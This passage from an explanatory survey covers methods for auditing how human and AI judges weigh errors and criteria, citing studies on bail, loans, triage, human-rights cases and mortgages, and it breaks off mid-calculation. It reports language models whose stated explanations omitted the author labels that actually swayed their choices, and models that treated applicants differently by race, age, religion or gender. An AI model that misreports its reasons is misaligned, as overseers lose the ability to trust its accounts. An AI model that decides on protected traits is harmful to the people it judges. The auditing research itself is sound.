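*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) handles selective labels with a randomised experiment. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a court judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person without a deposit or require cash bail. The county tested the Public Safety Assessment, an older scoring tool that applies a fixed formula to nine facts about a person's age and criminal history. Another formula turns its scores into a recommendation. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases. The court judge saw the recommendation in a random half of them.

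A false positive here is cash bail for someone who would have caused no trouble if released without it. Nobody can count these people directly. But because the cases were split at random, the two halves contain about the same share of people who would behave well, and the court judge either releases each of them or imposes needless bail. If seeing the recommendation leads to five more successful releases per hundred cases, it must also lead to five fewer needless bail decisions. Comparing successful releases therefore gives the difference in false positives between the halves, though not the total. Measured this way, the recommendation made no significant difference to the court judge's errors.

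The score never decided a case alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only put bounds on how it would have performed. When the court judge decided without seeing the score, the decision matched the score's recommendation in about 70% of cases. In 20.7%, the court judge released someone for whom the score recommended bail, and the outcome is on record. In the other 9.4%, the court judge required bail from someone for whom the score recommended release. The bounds come from assuming first that everyone in this last group would have misbehaved, and then that no one would. The cases in which the court judge saw the score narrow the range further.

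Even with this gap, the data show that the score alone would have imposed more needless bail. Whether the score is worse overall depends on the cost of each kind of error. Ben-Michael and colleagues divide the cost of a false positive by the cost of a false negative, which is the inverse of the cost ratio used so far.

| Outcome to prevent | Court judge preferred when a false positive costs at least |
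|---|---|
| Failure to appear in court | 1.63 times a false negative |
| New violent crime | 0.35 times a false negative |

Below these values the result is ambiguous, and the score alone was not preferable at any multiple from 0.01 to 100. Someone who thinks needless bail is twice as bad as a missed hearing therefore has reason to prefer the court judge, but the result is ambiguous for someone who thinks a violent crime is ten times as bad as needless bail. The results on missed hearings and on new crime in general were also ambiguous for white arrestees and for female arrestees.

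Ben-Michael and colleagues offer these interim results about an old points formula as an illustration of the method. They also tried Llama 3, a language model from 2024, on the same facts, and it too imposed more needless bail than the court judge. They prompted it to require bail if the risks were "too high", without saying how high. We can't learn much about current models from either result, but the design would work for any system whose recommendations researchers can compute for every case.

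### Groups that look worse than their members

Researchers often pool the decisions of many people and compare the resulting error rates with an algorithm's ROC curve. Feng and colleagues show that this comparison can make an algorithm look better than people who are just as good at assessing risk.

Suppose an algorithm's true positive rate (the share of defaulters it refuses) is the square root of its false positive rate (the share of good payers it refuses), and two loan officers rank applicants exactly as well as it does. The lenient officer refuses 4% of good payers and 20% of defaulters, and the strict one refuses 64% and 80%. Both pairs of rates lie on the algorithm's curve. If the officers handle equal numbers of similar applicants, together they refuse 34% of good payers and 50% of defaulters. When the algorithm refuses 34% of good payers, it refuses 58% of defaulters, so it seems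 to beat the officers by eight percentage points.

The curve bends downward, so a straight line between two points on it lies below the curve. The average of the two officers is on that line. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, a general result about averages and curves.

Among the Chinese doctors with at least 300 diagnoses whom Feng and colleagues studied, the average false positive rate was 24%, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. Because the doctors varied so much, Feng and colleagues compared each one with the algorithm individually and allowed for sampling error. The algorithm still outperformed 46.1% of them, so differing thresholds explain only part of the gap in performance.

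A single judge can fall below the curve in the same way if its cutoff varies from case to case, perhaps for good reasons such as the size of a loan. Feng and colleagues construct an example of a decision-maker who knows every risk perfectly but whose decisions look worse than random. They set this possibility aside by assuming that each doctor weighs each kind of error the same way for all patients. As a partial check, they looked at whether stricter doctors saw riskier patients and found no strong evidence that they did.

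Pooling also distorts estimates of how much weight people give one kind of error relative to the other. If one officer refuses above 5% and another above 25%, their combined decisions suggest a cutoff somewhere in between that neither applies. An auditor should infer each person's cutoff before describing the group.

### Wrong estimates that look like values

The main weakness of inverse decision theory is that a wrong estimate of risk looks like an unusual weighting of errors. Suppose an AI judge refuses every loan applicant whose true risk of default is above 10%. It may estimate risk correctly and treat a default as nine times as bad as a wrong refusal. Or it may treat a default as only four times as bad, which implies a 20% cutoff, but mistake a 10% risk for a 20% one. Its decisions could be the same in both cases, so observing more of them wouldn't show which is true.

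A judge that overstates the odds by some factor appears to have a cost ratio that is too high by the same factor. If it estimates a 10% risk (odds of 1 to 9) as 20% (odds of 1 to 4), it overstates the odds by a factor of 2.25, and its cost ratio appears to be 9 instead of 4. An auditor who reported this as a value divergence would be wrong, and the lender might rewrite its instructions when it should have corrected the estimates.

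One remedy is to ask the judge to estimate each risk, then use those estimates to infer how heavily it weighs each kind of error. This is much quicker with language models than with people.

### Language models and their own estimates

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, did this for four kinds of medical diagnosis. They asked a model for the probability that a patient was ill. In a separate conversation, they asked it to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer. Real decisions rarely divide cleanly at one cutoff, so they fitted a formula in which cheaper actions are more likely but not certain:

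Pr(action) = e^(−L(action)) / Σ e^(−L)

L is the expected cost of an action, calculated from the model's own probability, and the sum runs over all three actions. The fitted costs are those that make the observed decisions most likely, and only their ratios are meaningful.

The fitted costs accounted for 61–82% of each model's decisions. When Yamin and colleagues asked the models what costs they would use for the task, the costs they stated accounted for only 24–58%. The comparison favours the fitted costs because they were derived from the same decisions, but the gap is wide enough that an auditor shouldn't rely on a model's description of its own tradeoffs.

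Supplying a probability in the prompt also changed how heavily the models appeared to weigh each kind of error, even when the probability was the model's own earlier estimate. The models became less inclined to defer. This complicates the test of giving two judges the same estimate to see whether they still disagree, because the estimate can alter the tradeoff the auditor is trying to measure.

Adding random noise of about 10% to the stated probabilities moved the typical cost ratio by at most 2.5%, because random errors largely cancel out. But a model that overstates every risk would still mislead the auditor.

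*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to newer models and 1,248 versions of emergency cases. An earlier study had found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, sent only 48% of clear emergencies to an emergency department. GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind the service, and the other models tested all ranked these patients by urgency very well, with AUCs of at least 0.95. Much of the failure therefore seems to come from how the service weighed missed emergencies against unnecessary emergency visits.

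When Yamin and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly half, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. A lower cutoff alone would normally increase unnecessary referrals too, so part of the original problem was probably that the model's decisions didn't follow consistently from its estimates.

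When the models weren't told how bad one kind of error was relative to the other, the ratios implied by their decisions varied widely, even for the same model at different reasoning settings. When given a ratio, GPT-5.4 followed it closely across the range from 1:100 to 100:1. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 moved in the right direction but not as far as instructed, especially at the extremes.

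Most of the models also gave poorly calibrated probabilities. Events they rated at 30%, for example, didn't happen 30% of the time. Yamin and colleagues suggest that a hospital choose its cutoff by testing the model on cases its own clinicians have reviewed. This can produce the decisions the hospital wants, but it doesn't show whether the problem was the model's probability estimates or the weight it gave each kind of error.

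### Acting on stated costs

An estimate from a separate conversation is useful only if the model also acts on it. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, October 2026) tested this on six small open models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families. The study combined each of 200 cases from 20 datasets with five pairs of costs. It also described each decision in eight ways, for example as an insurance purchase or a bet, without changing the cutoff that the costs implied.

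In one case, a model must decide whether to give academic support to a student who might drop out of university. The penalty is 100 for needless support and 1,000 for a missed dropout, so support is worthwhile at any risk above about 9%. If a model puts the risk at 30% but withholds support, its decision is inconsistent with its own estimate. When the models had to answer without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of their decisions were inconsistent with the probability stated in the same answer.

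The probabilities also changed when the prompt mentioned payoffs, even though the evidence about the case was the same. They shifted by 16 to 24 percentage points after allowing for sampling noise. An auditor who combines a risk such a model stated separately with its later decision may therefore infer a cost ratio that the model never applied.

Reasoning step by step reduced the contradictions to 5–8% in three of the larger models. Further training on worked examples brought them below 2% in the same models, but only when the decision was described in a way that had appeared in training. The problem may be smaller in more capable systems. In the triage study, Yamin and colleagues found that a single cost ratio and the model's own estimates generally accounted for 80–100% of its decisions.

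The small models were also poor at detecting missing costs. Yamin and colleagues replaced one or both costs in half of the cases with an irrelevant detail, such as how long the intervention takes. Answering without reasoning, the untrained models correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in 11–43% of cases. After training, they did so in 85% or more.

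## Inferring how much weight a judge gives each criterion

Many decisions require a judge to weigh several criteria, not just two kinds of error. A grant panel weighs originality against feasibility, and a court weighs a long delay against the reasons for it. An auditor needs to know each judge's criterion weights, meaning how strongly each feature of a case affects the decision when the other features stay the same. The auditor can estimate these weights from the judge's decisions, much as inverse decision theory estimates a cost ratio.

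### The lens model

Psychologists were inferring how human experts weigh criteria long before AI judges existed. Their usual framework is the *lens model*, which Egon Brunswik developed for research on visual perception. People often can't observe what they are judging, such as tomorrow's weather, so they infer it from imperfect signs, or *cues*, such as today's temperature and rainfall. In *Brunswik's Lens Model*, Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025) compare the cues to a lens through which a person views the object. One side of the model describes how closely each cue is related to the truth, and the other describes how closely it is related to the person's judgement.

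The psychologist Kenneth Hammond applied the model to clinical judgement in 1955. Ten clinical psychologists had estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. Hammond fitted a formula to each psychologist's estimates:

estimate = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + b₄x₄

Each x is the value of one cue from the inkblot test, and the b in front of it is that cue's weight. The constant b₀ sets the general level of the estimates. The fitting method, *regression*, finds the values of b that bring the formula's estimates closest to the psychologist's.

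*Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) reports that formulas fitted on 39 of the patients predicted the psychologists' estimates for the other 39 well, with a median correlation of 0.85. Hammond also found that some psychologists relied on cues that were no guide to intelligence and others neglected useful ones. A fitted weight describes a pattern in someone's decisions, and different ways of thinking could produce the same pattern, so these results don't show that the psychologists did the arithmetic in their heads. Later researchers captured people's judgements with much simpler rules, some of which use only one cue.

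Hammond also described a study in which nobody knew the right answers. A physician and a psychologist judged how patients would respond to surgical anaesthesia, and Hammond compared their two formulas with each other. An auditor can do the same with an AI judge by fitting one formula to the reference's decisions and another to the AI judge's, then comparing the weights.

Judges can differ in their weights without differing in their values. If a loan officer uses rent records only to predict default, the records have a best weight, which the lender can find by looking at who repaid. But if a foundation values originality for its own sake, nobody can use later events to show that it gives originality too much weight.

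Hammond and Leonard Adelman used this distinction to settle a dispute in Denver. In 1974 the city's police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, and civil liberties groups objected. Both sides argued about particular bullets, and so confused what a bullet does with what a police bullet ought to do. Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers which properties mattered, and the policymakers named stopping power, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on those properties. Weighting the three equally pointed to a bullet that had more stopping power than the standard one and was less likely to injure people, and the city adopted it.

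### Factorial audits

It is often hard to infer weights from past decisions because cases tend to meet or fail several criteria together. Suppose an AI judge refuses every loan applicant who has missed payments and ignores whether their income is steady. An auditor could look at 100 past files or write 100 new ones.

| Income | Missed payments | Past files | Made-up files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Yes | 40 | 25 |
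| Irregular | No | 10 | 25 |
| Steady | Yes | 10 | 25 |
| Steady | No | 40 | 25 |

Among the past files, the AI judge refuses 40 of the 50 applicants with irregular incomes and only 10 of the 50 with steady ones. Income seems to matter a great deal, although the AI judge ignores it and relies on another feature that often accompanies irregular income. Regression can correct for this, but only 20 files have one feature without the other. If the two always occurred together, no method could separate their effects.

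Among the made-up files, the AI judge refuses 25 of 50 applicants in both income groups, so the auditor can see that income has no effect. This is a *factorial audit*. The auditor varies the features independently, so that each value of one feature appears equally often with every value of the others. The effect of a feature is then a difference between two averages:

effect = refusal rate with the feature − refusal rate without it

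Both income groups contain the same share of people who missed payments, so missed payments can't distort the comparison. The auditor also keeps the rest of the file the same, so only income can explain a difference in the judge's decisions.

Each yes-or-no feature doubles the number of combinations, so ten features give 1,024. An AI judge can work through all of them, but people can't, so studies of people use a selection. Dhami and Ayton, whose work Dhami and Mumpower describe, mailed 41 hypothetical bail cases to 81 British court judges. The cases varied in nine cues, such as the seriousness of the offence and the strength of the defendant's ties to the community. Seven were repeats, used to measure how consistent each court judge was. Another seven were left out of the fitting and used to test the fitted formulas. Both precautions are just as useful with an AI judge.

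Valeria Lerman and Yaniv Dover ran a much larger comparison, with more than 43,000 simulated decisions by language models and about a thousand human participants. The decisions included how much to lend a small business owner and whether to trust a babysitter. According to Hebrew University's *The Hidden Logic Behind AI’s Judgments of People* (2026), both people and models favoured those who seemed competent, honest and kind. People tended to blend these traits into one overall impression, while the models scored them more or less separately. The models also lent or donated different amounts depending on a person's age, religion or gender, even when every other detail was identical, and some models rewarded a trait that others penalised.

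Because the descriptions were otherwise the same, we can be fairly confident that these traits caused the differences. It is less clear that the differences reflect values, because a model that lends more to older people may predict that they will repay more often. An auditor would also have to ask for the model's estimate of the risk.

A factorial audit can also show that the weight of one feature depends on another. Suppose a judge refuses only applicants who have both an irregular income and missed payments. Missed payments decide the outcome for everyone with an irregular income and make no difference to anyone else. Their average effect is 50 percentage points in the balanced set of files, but it would be 10 points in a town where one applicant in ten has an irregular income. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that when cues combine in ways like this, the importance of a single cue may be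 impossible to determine. Reporting the two effects separately makes more sense than averaging them.

The main objection to factorial audits is that they produce strange cases. Brunswik and Hammond wanted researchers to use cases with the same statistical properties as the ones they hoped to draw conclusions about. An applicant with a perfect rent record and four recent defaults is rare, and a judge might treat such a file differently from real ones. But realistic cases bring back the correlations between cues, as Hammond and colleagues acknowledged. An auditor can estimate the weights from made-up files and then check whether they predict the judge's decisions on real ones.

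### Comparing two sets of weights

Suppose the foundation's human panel gives originality a weight of 3 and feasibility a weight of 1, while its AI judge reverses these weights. To compare proposals X and Y, each judge subtracts Y's score from X's on each criterion, multiplies the difference by that criterion's weight, and adds the results. It prefers X if the total is positive.

| Proposal X compared with Y | Panel (3, 1) | AI judge (1, 3) |
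|---|---|---|
| One point better on both | +4, chooses X | +4, chooses X |
| One point more original, one point less feasible | +2, chooses X | −2, chooses Y |
| Four points more original, one point less feasible | +11, chooses X | +1, chooses X |

The judges disagree in only some conflict cases. They disagree in the middle row but agree in the row below it, where X is so much more original that even the AI judge prefers it. With these weights, they disagree only when the larger advantage on one criterion is less than three times the smaller advantage on the other.

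A common measure of how similar two sets of weights are is the *cosine similarity*, which is the cosine of the angle between them when each is drawn as an arrow:

cos θ = (3 × 1 + 1 × 3) / (√(3² + 1²) × √(1² + 3²)) = 6 / 10 = 0.6

The numerator multiplies the two judges' weights on each criterion and adds the products. Dividing by the lengths of the arrows ensures that only their directions count. A value of 1 means the judges weigh the criteria in the same proportions, 0 means their weights are unrelated, and −1 means their weights are exactly opposed.

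How often the two judges disagree depends on the proposals as well as the weights. If differences in originality and feasibility follow bell curves of the same width and are unrelated to each other, the share of disagreements is the angle divided by 180°. The angle here is 53°, so the judges disagree on about 30% of pairs. But if the two criteria have a correlation of 0.8, because good applicants tend to write proposals that are both original and feasible, the judges disagree on only about 11%, even though their weights are the same. Dhami and Mumpower call this *false agreement*. They also describe *false disagreement*, in which two people share the same principles but apply them inconsistently.

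The lens model equation, which Hammond and colleagues introduced in 1964, shows how large these effects can be. For two judges, leaving out a term that is usually small, it says that

r = G × R₁ × R₂

Here r is the correlation between the two judges' scores, and G is the correlation between the scores that their fitted formulas would give. R₁ and R₂ measure how closely each judge follows their own formula. Two people with identical weights have a G of 1, but if each has an R of 0.8, their scores correlate at only 0.64. The panel and the AI judge have opposite priorities, but if both are perfectly consistent and the criteria correlate at 0.8, their scores correlate at 0.95. An evaluator who looked only at the correlations between scores would conclude that the panel and the AI judge have more similar priorities than the two people do.

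People often apply their weights inconsistently. In experiments that Berndt Brehmer reviewed in 1976, pairs of people who gave the criteria conflicting weights worked on a series of cases together. Their weights became more similar, but they kept disagreeing because each person also became less consistent.

### Ten models and the European Court of Human Rights

Weller and Barkett used these methods to compare language models with the European Court of Human Rights. They took 1,000 decisions on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a fair trial. The court had found a violation in half of them. GPT-5.4-mini coded each case for 45 yes-or-no cues about matters such as delay, access to a lawyer and the integrity of the tribunal. Ten models then used a structured profile of each case to decide whether there had been a violation.

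Weller and Barkett fitted the weights with ridge logistic regression. Logistic regression works like Hammond's formula but predicts the probability of a yes-or-no decision. The ridge penalty pulls all the weights towards zero, which keeps them from becoming extreme when cues are rare or overlap. Weller and Barkett then calculated the cosine similarity between each model's weights and the court's.

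| Model | Similarity to the court's weights |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.84 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.82 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.75 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.71 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.59 |
| Mistral Large | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 0.06 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.06 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.21 |

More expensive models and models with better scores on general tests were no closer to the court. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano come from the same company and generation, yet they are at opposite ends of the table. An organisation that switched to a smaller model to save money could therefore end up with quite different criterion weights.

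A model's similarity to the court had a correlation of 0.85 with its accuracy across 30 results, from ten models under three sets of instructions. In the same researchers' study of German credit decisions, a model's accuracy did not reliably indicate how much weight it gave each criterion.

Weller and Barkett also told the models which cues the court treated as strong, moderate or weak indicators. Eight of the ten models moved closer to the court, but the change was statistically significant for only three. GPT-5.4-nano rose from −0.21 to about 0.70, Claude Haiku 4.5 from −0.06 to about 0.63, and MiniMax M2.7 from 0.59 to about 0.77. The models that were already close to the court had little room to improve.

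Another set of instructions described how a model's weights differed from the court's and told it to correct itself. This worked about as well for Claude Haiku 4.5, but it reduced Grok 4.1 Fast's similarity by 0.35. An auditor who gives a model this feedback should measure its weights again.

The large improvements show that GPT-5.4-nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 could recognise many of the relevant facts and use them differently when told to, so poor reading probably doesn't explain the whole gap. But the models didn't necessarily have different values. Which facts make a trial unfair is partly a question of law, and a model that doesn't know the court's case law would also weigh those facts wrongly.

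The court's weights describe only roughly how it decides. The formula fitted to its decisions had an AUC of 0.714, so the 45 cues, or the way the formula combines them, miss much of what influenced the court's decisions. Any errors GPT-5.4-mini made in reading the cases when it coded them would also distort the weights.

### What a similarity score leaves out

Cosine similarity doesn't measure overall strictness, because the formula uses the weights but not the constant b₀ or the cutoff for a yes. Two foundations could both give originality three times the weight of feasibility, while one funds every proposal that scores 20 points and the other requires 30. Their similarity would still be 1, so the auditor has to compare the cutoffs separately.

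A single similarity score can hide a serious disagreement about one criterion. Suppose two judges give all 45 cues weights of equal size but count one cue in opposite directions. Their similarity is (44 − 1) / 45, or 0.96. If that cue is the applicant's nationality, the score is badly misleading, so an auditor should also compare the weights one by one.

The similarity score also depends on the units used for each criterion. If the foundation measured feasibility on a scale with twice as many points, each judge's weight on it would halve, and the similarity between the panel and the AI judge would rise from 0.60 to 0.68 even though their decisions had not changed. Weller and Barkett avoided this problem by putting all the cues on a common scale before fitting the weights.

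A harder problem is that judges may use cues the auditor never recorded. Weller and Barkett note that such cues are absent from the fitted weights and therefore from the similarity score. Unrecorded cues can also distort the weights of recorded ones. If an AI judge favours polished writing and the auditor recorded only education, the judge will seem to favour educated applicants, because they tend to write more polished applications. A factorial audit avoids this distortion if the auditor changes the applicant's education without changing the application's wording.

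Misreading a cue can look like giving it little weight. Suppose a loan officer adds three points for a good rent record and one point for a steady income, but misreads the rent record in a third of files. The officer gives the three points to two-thirds of applicants with good records and one-third of those with bad ones. On average, a good record is worth only one point more than a bad one, so the fitted weights are 1 and 1 instead of 3 and 1. The auditor would wrongly report that the officer doesn't care much about rent, and would miss that the officer needs to read the records more carefully.

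An AI judge can also pick up a cue and still fail to use it. *Represented but misread* (2026) applied the lens model equation both to language models' answers and to the information that researchers could extract from inside the models. One task was to tell truthful reviews from deceptive ones. After the later stages of training, all the models treated long, detailed reviews as truthful, although that cue had almost no correlation with truthfulness (0.03). They ignored the use of words like "I" and "my", which was the most informative single cue (a correlation of −0.33). These are failures of competence, since each review was either truthful or deceptive. If the task had no right answers, an auditor could easily mistake the same pattern of weights for a set of values.

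### Separating perception from priorities

One way to deal with misreading is to ask the judge about each criterion separately. *JudgeProfile* did this with 21 language models and 50,013 pairs of answers to the same question. Each model chose the better answer in each pair. In separate requests, it judged which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness or detail. It made each attribute comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers.

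Models that disagreed about which answer was better often agreed about the answers' attributes. Two models agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons when they chose different winners, and on 91.9% when they chose the same winner. In one example, 19 models compared two answers about home workouts. All 19 found answer B more specific, and the 18 that gave a consistent verdict on insight all found answer A more insightful, but eight models preferred A overall and eleven preferred B.

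The 85.9% figure comes from a selective subset of the data. It excludes the two smallest models, which usually chose whichever answer came second, and counts only the 22% of comparisons in which both models gave a definite verdict that stayed the same when the order changed. When *JudgeProfile* used only one order, agreement fell to 69.5%. With all 21 models, agreement also varied a lot between attributes. When two models chose different winners, they agreed 91.5% of the time about which answer was more harmful, but only 64.2% of the time about which was more factually accurate. Some of their disagreements about the winner were therefore probably disagreements about facts.

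The fitted weights are better evidence of different priorities. *JudgeProfile* used logistic regression to predict each model's choices from its own attribute verdicts, and got about 82% of them right. Separate halves of the data gave very similar weights for the same model, with a reliability between 0.91 and 0.99, but the weights of different models had an average correlation of only 0.61. In a simulation where all the models had identical weights, the average correlation was 0.94, so random error can't explain most of the difference.

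The models' weights might still have differed because the models judged the answers' attributes differently. To test this, *JudgeProfile* fitted everyone's weights again using the same majority verdict on each attribute. The average correlation was 0.58, slightly lower than before, so the differences in weights persisted even with shared verdicts.

A more direct test used pairs of models that agreed on every attribute they could be compared on, of which there were at least 20. They still chose different winners in 14.5% of cases. This number may overstate the role of priorities. Each model chose a winner only once, with the answers in only one order, so some of the disagreements could be due to noise or a preference for whichever answer came first.

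A judge's choices also clearly depend on how it perceives the attributes. When *JudgeProfile* replaced a model's attribute verdicts with another model's, the formula's accuracy at predicting the first model's choices fell from 82.2% to 73.9%. Replacing the weights instead reduced accuracy only to 79.9%. We can't conclude that perception matters more, because the two replacements aren't the same size, but an auditor who measured only the weights would miss a good deal of what affects the model's choices.

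If a judge perceives cases well but has the wrong priorities, it should be possible to change its weights and keep its perceptions. *JudgeProfile* tested this by fitting new weights to reference labels from people, AI systems or existing tests. On pairs not used in the fitting, average agreement with the labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 models improved. The average gain was 3.99 percentage points after excluding one of the 17 datasets, whose labels were unusually easy to predict from style.

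This method needs few labels. With 256 per dataset, it did better than retraining on the same labels for all four models. When all the labels were available, though, retraining did better for three of the four. Even with the new weights, the models disagreed with more than a quarter of the labels. The remaining disagreement could come from models misperceiving attributes, inconsistent labels, or priorities that a weighted sum can't express.

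*JudgeProfile* also tried naming the six most important attributes in the instructions. This raised agreement with the labels for all four models tested, but for one of them, Qwen3.5-4B, the similarity between the fitted weights and the target fell from 0.59 to 0.54. An organisation that rewrites its instructions and sees a higher agreement score can't assume that the AI judge has adopted its priorities.

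### Stated reasons and fitted weights

Asking an AI judge for its reasons would be much easier than fitting weights to thousands of decisions. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested whether such reasons can be trusted. The researchers gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories, and asked each model to choose the better text in each pair and briefly explain why. They added labels about who had written each text and when, then swapped the labels without changing the texts.

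GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when that answer was labelled 2025 and the other 1950, but only 42% of the time when the labels were swapped. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the difference was 16 percentage points. GPT-4o also favoured answers that supposedly came from an expert over those from an unknown source, by 18 points. The models' explanations referred to qualities such as clarity and completeness, and none mentioned a label.

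Both models are now old. With only 100 pairs, the smallest shifts that Marioriyad and colleagues report could be due to chance. The prompt also asked for a brief explanation of why the chosen text was better, not for everything that had influenced the choice. A direct question about the dates might have produced a more honest answer, but an auditor who read only the explanations would have had no reason to ask.

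Stated reasons can also exaggerate a feature's importance. In Weller and Barkett's credit study, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8% of cases, but judging by the fitted weights, the models on average relied on it less than the original lender had.

People have similar difficulties, though perhaps less severe than psychologists once thought. In the early studies that Dhami and Mumpower review, people couldn't say accurately how much weight they gave each cue, but they did better when researchers showed them several sets of weights and asked them to pick out their own. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked people in five studies to make choices, such as which home to rent, and then to describe how they had made them. The researchers compared these descriptions with models fitted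 to the choices and concluded that people often know how they made such choices, and know this better than well-informed observers do.

An apparent gap between stated and fitted weights can also come from how a researcher measures the criteria. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed data from 1,396 people who had said how important seven qualities of AI answers were to them, then rated 29,347 answers. Chen and colleagues first measured the qualities with simple features of the text, for example by counting numbers and capitalised words to measure how factual an answer was. By these measures, people's stated priorities had almost no connection with their ratings.

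The result changed when Chen and colleagues replaced the word counts with other people's opinions of the AI models. People who cared more about a quality gave higher ratings to models that others considered strong in it. These people had been fairly consistent, but the word counts were a poor measure of what they meant by "factual".

Length, which the survey hadn't asked about, was the feature most strongly associated with the ratings. Chen and colleagues found that an answer one standard deviation longer than the others got about 5.6 more points out of 100, after they controlled for the other features they measured. People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight, so specific requests were evidence of how much length mattered to them, even though their general priorities didn't cover it.

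An auditor can use an AI judge's explanations in a similar way, as a list of features to test. If the explanation for refusing the carpenter a loan is her irregular income, the auditor can change the file to show a steady income, leave the rest unchanged and see whether the AI judge now approves the loan. The auditor should also vary features that aren't in the explanation, such as the date on the application or the length of her cover letter.

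## Loan decisions with similar accuracy and different refusals

If a bank refuses the carpenter's loan, it can't lose the $18,000, but it gives up the interest she would probably have paid, and she may have to do without the van. The bank is also supposed to treat her like any other applicant with the same finances. A lender therefore has to balance default losses, lost customers, access to credit and equal treatment, but an accuracy score counts only wrong approvals and wrong refusals.

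Part of this balance can be calculated. Suppose a good loan earns the lender 5% of the amount lent and a default loses 45% of it. The refusal rule then gives a cutoff of 5 / (5 + 45), or 10%. The AI judge uses the same cutoff, so it would suit a lender with these margins that cared only about profit.

The cutoff rises to 10 / (10 + 45), or 18%, if the lender charges enough to earn 10% on a good loan. The same cutoff applies if the lender keeps its price and counts the harm to a refused good payer as worth another 5%. An auditor who sees only approvals and refusals can't tell whether a lender charges more or cares more about access, and so needs the interest rates too.

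### Five models and a German bank

The credit study by Weller and Barkett used the German consumer loan records from the UCI repository. Five language models classified 600 customers as good or bad risks. The bank had rated 300 of them good and 300 bad. Because the set is balanced, we can estimate how many customers of each kind a model approved from its accuracy and approval rate. DeepSeek-v3.2, for example, approved 33 customers and matched the bank on 315, so it must have approved 15 more good customers than bad ones, or 24 good and 9 bad.

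| Model | Accuracy | Approval rate | Good customers approved | Bad customers approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 52.5% | 5.5% | 24 | 9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.5% | 9.2% | 38 | 17 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 48.8% | 37.5% | 109 | 116 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 44.2% | 50.5% | 134 | 169 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 48.3% | 68.0% | 199 | 209 |

DeepSeek-v3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini are only about four percentage points apart in accuracy, but DeepSeek-v3.2 refuses 92% of the good customers and GPT-5.4-mini refuses 34%. A bank that chose between them by accuracy could end up lending to very few of its good customers or to most of them.

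However, none of these models was a competent judge. Flipping a coin would be 50% accurate, while a simple formula fitted to the bank's own ratings reached 71.5%. The UCI repository assigns these records a penalty of 5 for approving a bad customer and 1 for refusing a good one. DeepSeek-v3.2's errors would add up to 321 and GPT-5.4-mini's to 1,146, but refusing all 600 customers would add up to only 300. The study is good evidence that models with similar accuracy can have very different approval rates, but it is not an example of capable judges with different values.

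Each model still applied a fairly stable rule. Formulas based on the customers' features predicted its decisions well, with AUCs between 0.91 and 0.94. The rules had little to do with the bank's ratings, and the cosine similarity between a model's weights and the bank's was never above 0.06.

The bank's ratings also depended on characteristics that anti-discrimination law now protects. Weller and Barkett measured the share of each judge's total weighting that fell on each feature. The bank gave 0.16 to sex and marital status, which the records combine, the same as it gave to housing and to property. It gave 0.13 to whether the customer was a foreign worker. The models gave less weight to both protected features, averaging 0.08 for sex and marital status and 0.11 for foreign-worker status.

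Weller and Barkett then told the models how the bank had weighted the features. Accuracy stayed near chance, but the models' average weight on the customer's checking account rose from 0.18 to 0.35, and their average weight on the length of the loan rose from 0.06 to 0.18. The weight on foreign-worker status fell in four models and stayed the same in Grok 4.1 Fast, while the average weight on sex and marital status barely changed. The models may have resisted the discriminatory part of the bank's policy, as Weller and Barkett suggest, but the weights are relative, so a larger weight on the checking account leaves less for the other features.

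Feedback about strictness could also make a model overcorrect badly. When the researchers told Grok 4.1 Fast that it approved far fewer customers than the bank's usual 70%, its approval rate jumped from 37.5% to 99.5%.

The bank's ratings are a questionable reference, but a similar problem appears when models are compared against repayment. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) tested three small language models from 2024 on records from LendingClub, a US lending platform, and compared them with LightGBM, a statistical method trained on loans with known outcomes. The language models identified important signs of risk but ranked the features quite differently from LightGBM. Because the task was only to predict repayment, mistakes about risk explain those differences better than values do.

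### Identical mortgage applications with a different race

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2024, last revised August 2025), Bowen, Stein and colleagues ran a factorial audit of mortgage decisions. They took 1,000 real applications that US lenders had disclosed for 2022 and made six versions of each, changing only the applicant's race (Black or white) and credit score (640, 715 or 790). They then used a language model to recommend whether to approve each loan and to choose an interest rate between 3% and 10%.

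GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval for Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than for otherwise identical white applicants. Bowen and colleagues converted this gap into credit-score points. An increase of 61 points raised the approval rate by 4.3 percentage points, so a Black applicant would have needed about

(8.5 / 4.3) × 61 ≈ 120

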